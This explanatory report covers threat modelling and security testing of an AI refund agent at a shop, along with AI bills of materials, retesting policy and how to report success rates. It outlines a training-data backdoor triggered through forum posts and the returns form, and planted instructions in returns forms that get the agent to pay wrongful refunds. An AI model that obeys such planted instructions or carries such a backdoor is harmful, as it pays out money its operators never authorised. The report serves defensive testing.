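A backdoor planted through training data works only if the attacker can both add training examples and put the trigger into the model's input. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' example, the attacker teaches an image filter to accept banned advertisements that carry a hidden pattern. The attack fails if the attacker can't afford the advertising space, because then the pattern never reaches the filter. At the shop, an attacker can add training examples through the forum and submit the trigger through the returns form.

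The rule is deliberately cautious, so it also flags attacks that would probably fail. The maintainers might filter out the invented conversations, or there might be too few of them to teach the model anything. The tester doesn't need to find out, because she can replace the model with a short script that always answers "yes", ask for a refund on an item that nobody has returned, and see whether the plugin pays. It pays on the first attempt, and the result doesn't depend on chance. The shop can then have the plugin check the warehouse's records instead, which closes this path whatever the trigger is.

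### What the published methods make visible

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 named tests in four layers: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. At least four apply to the attack on the shop. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model layer, the tests for fine-tuning poisoning and plugin boundary violations are in the infrastructure layer, and the test for indirect prompt injection is in the application layer. A list like this makes a missing test easy to notice. But if the shop gave these four tests to four people, each might report a pass without anyone having checked how the parts combine.

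To connect the tests, a team needs the guide's chapter on threat modelling, which includes a section mapping OWASP's threats onto a system's architecture. The guide's files also include a threat-model diagram from Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google's *SAIF risk map components* adds data, training and model development to the code, infrastructure and applications that testers already know. A shared map helps testers confirm they mean the same part of the system, but someone still has to decide where a returns form belongs on it. OWASP classifies the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work, so the details may well change.

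The review questions that Marshall and colleagues wrote for Microsoft in 2019 are better for identifying outsiders. Reviewers must say who can contribute to the training data, and how they would attack their data sources to harm a competitor. The second question could easily have led the shop to the forum. Reviewers must also list outside data providers and software suppliers, and explain how they verify each one's trustworthiness. None of the questions concerns plugins or retrieved documents, which few products used in 2019.

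Microsoft's advice of February 2026 starts with what a company wants to protect, before considering attacks. The assets include customers' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and the team has to state what the system must never do. At the shop, the rule "never refund an item we haven't received" raises the question of who confirms to the plugin that an item has arrived. Microsoft also writes that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. The refund attack fits this pattern, but Microsoft attributes the observation to "many teams" and gives no figures.

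Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel offer the most systematic way to find combinations. They sort a system's assets into eight types, including some that are easy to overlook, such as the criteria a team uses to validate its model. For each asset, the team records which of nine abilities an attacker could gain: four degrees of reading, four of writing, and the ability to make the asset unavailable. The team does this once and can then check new attacks against the record.

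They also ask teams to write down what they assume about components made elsewhere, and why, so that colleagues can at least challenge those assumptions. A team might trust a model because of its producer's reputation, records of where it came from, or its wide use and the research on it. Popularity is weak evidence by itself, as the fake OpenAI model at the top of Hugging Face's trending list showed.

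CoSAI gives more attention to how people make a model. Its guidance covers web crawlers, data-cleaning tools and the storage that holds a model between one team's work and the next, where an insider could alter the weights. It recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin, checksum and processing steps, and a tamper-proof record of the proportions in which developers mix their sources. In CoSAI's example, 80 per cent comes from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. With a manifest from the contractor, the shop could have seen that its agent was trained partly on forum posts.

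A small company doesn't need to use all five methods in full. It could start with Microsoft's question about what must never happen, then use the 2019 questions and CoSAI's manifest to add suppliers to the map. Next, it could use the rule from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues to check for combinations, and finally read OWASP's list to find any tests the company has forgotten.

### Bills of materials for AI

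Much of the shop's map is an inventory, and governments have begun to standardise such inventories. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines such a bill as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a company can search its bills of materials to see which of its products contain that package.

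Official support for including AI goes back to at least 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which stated that year that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of agencies from the seven countries, published minimum elements for an AI bill. There are 50 elements in seven groups:

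- the bill itself, with its author, date and signature
- the system as a whole, with its components and the flow of data between them
- the models
- the datasets
- the infrastructure
- the security controls
- measures of security and performance

For each model, the bill lists the producer, version, hash, training method and the earlier model it came from. For each dataset, it lists the origin, the hash, and how people collected and labelled the data.

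These elements are voluntary and add to the minimum elements for software in general. CISA and agencies from other countries updated the general elements in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a US list from 2021. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a general SBOM in their technical documentation.

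A bill of materials would help the shop most after somebody else discovers a problem. Suppose the dataset's maintainers announce that their fourth release contained planted conversations. If the bill names that release, the shop could find out within minutes that its agent is affected. Otherwise it would have to ask the contractor, who may not have kept a record.

However, a bill cannot record how the agent responds to the name of the invented depot. It can list a model's security test scores and known weaknesses, but somebody has to discover a weakness first. Testers can often identify a known flaw in an ordinary package from its version number, but they could not tell from two models' hashes which model was safer. Two models that differ only in their random seed could have identical entries apart from the hash, yet D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that they may behave differently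 on unusual inputs.

The G7 list also has no separate element for how much an agent may do on its own. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding one, because it would help people judge the damage a compromise could do, but decided against it for now. The group notes that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The shop should therefore record the agent's €50 limit in its own map.

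The other weakness is the quality of the information suppliers provide. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the standard summary of a model's purpose and limits. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. *Signing ML Artifacts* (CoSAI, 2025) proposes signing such records, which can reveal tampering but doesn't fill in missing entries.

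The G7 guidance usefully recommends marking a value as unknown when a producer gives no version number, or when the person compiling the bill can't calculate a file's hash because they can't get the file. The shop can copy these entries into the last column of its map. The working group acknowledges that a bill does not protect a supply chain by itself, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

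### When to test again

OWASP AI Exchange warns that updating a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. It recommends recording the versions of these parts together. A test result therefore applies to the combination of versions tested.

The shop can't repeat every test each week, but it can use the map to help decide which ones to repeat. A reasonable policy might look like this.

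| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, or its fine-tuning, even on the same data | Every test |
| The agent's instructions, a filter's threshold or the search settings | Every test that depends on what the agent writes or decides |
| A plugin's permissions or description | Tests of that plugin, alone and paired with each of the others |
| Who can add documents | Tests with planted instructions, in the form that the new contributors can supply |
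| The threats, because a supplier reports a break-in or someone publishes a new attack | Tests of the affected parts, with the attack adapted to the shop's system |
| The model that grades the test results | A sample of old answers, graded by both versions |

The last row is easy to forget. Many teams use a language model to decide whether each reply passes, and an update to that model can change the measured failure rate even when the agent stays the same. CoSAI includes evaluation code in the supply chain partly because a weak evaluation can let vulnerabilities through.

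Some parts change too often, or with too little notice, for this policy to work. Customers submit returns forms all day, so the shop has to run scheduled tests of the route by which forms enter the store. The payment company may update its plugin without telling anyone. Sending the same few requests every night would reveal some of these changes, but a person would still have to work out whether they matter.

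### Reporting a result that holds only some of the time

Suppose the tester writes 20 returns forms, each with a different planted instruction, and runs each ten times. In 6 of the 200 runs, the agent pays a refund it should have refused. The tester would mislead the shop if she reported that the agent resists 97 per cent of attacks.

If the runs were independent and typical of what attackers will try, the true failure rate would probably lie between about 1 and 6 per cent. But all six failures might have come from one form of attack, which would then have worked in six of its ten runs. An attacker who found that form would have no reason to use any other. The report should therefore give the result for each form of attack as well as the total.

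OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to record the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with each result. For the shop, a useful entry might read:

With model 2.1, instructions 14 and plugin 5.0, an attacker who could only submit returns forms obtained a wrongful refund in 6 of 200 runs, all with the same one of the 20 forms. The tester spent two days on the forms and knew how the filter worked. She did not try forms in other languages or with pictures.

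The entry includes what the attacker could do and how hard the tester tried, so a reader can judge how far to trust the number. The final sentence is there so the next tester knows where to start.

Limits that ordinary code enforces belong in a separate part of the report. If the plugin refuses any refund above €50, requests for €50.00 and €50.01 test that limit better than hundreds of conversations would. If it also stops after 20 refunds a day, the agent can't lose the shop more than €1,000 a day in refunds, provided the plugin's code is correct. The shop's managers can act on that figure without knowing how often the agent fails.

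Reports usually rank problems by multiplying the harm each could do by its likelihood. Microsoft argues that this makes rare problems in very large systems look safer than they are, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking problems by harm alone and using likelihood to decide how to respond. For example, a company might have staff handle rare, severe failures but would need automatic controls for frequent ones.

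Microsoft's example assumes billions of interactions a day. A shop with 20,000 conversations a day would have a one-in-a-million accident about once every 50 days, so multiplication is less misleading for the shop's accidents. Multiplication is still a poor guide to attacks, because they don't happen at random.

### Whether mapping finds more flaws

None of these methods seems to come with a measurement of whether teams using it find more flaws than other teams. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to two systems. The first uses a company's documents to answer questions. They conclude that clever wording could get past the filter around its model, though an experienced tester would probably have suspected this without a map.

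The second example is closer to the refund attack. An agent that writes software can edit a project's list of packages and run the command that downloads them. An attacker publishes a harmful package under the same name as one of the company's internal packages, and the agent downloads the wrong one. The danger comes from the combination of the two permissions, and a map should reveal this kind of flaw. But these are illustrations by the method's designers, with no second team for comparison.

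Real incidents provide some indirect support for mapping trust boundaries. EchoLeak depended on failures at two boundaries, and Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's systems through suppliers' software. A good map would have marked these places, but it might not have led anyone to the EchoLeak flaw in time, since Microsoft had already built defences against this type of attack.

A fair trial of mapping would give several teams the same agent, the same planted flaws and the same number of hours, and ask half of them to map the trust boundary first. The result isn't obvious, because the mapping teams would have less time to attack the system. They might find more of the flaws that involve several components and fewer of the simple ones.
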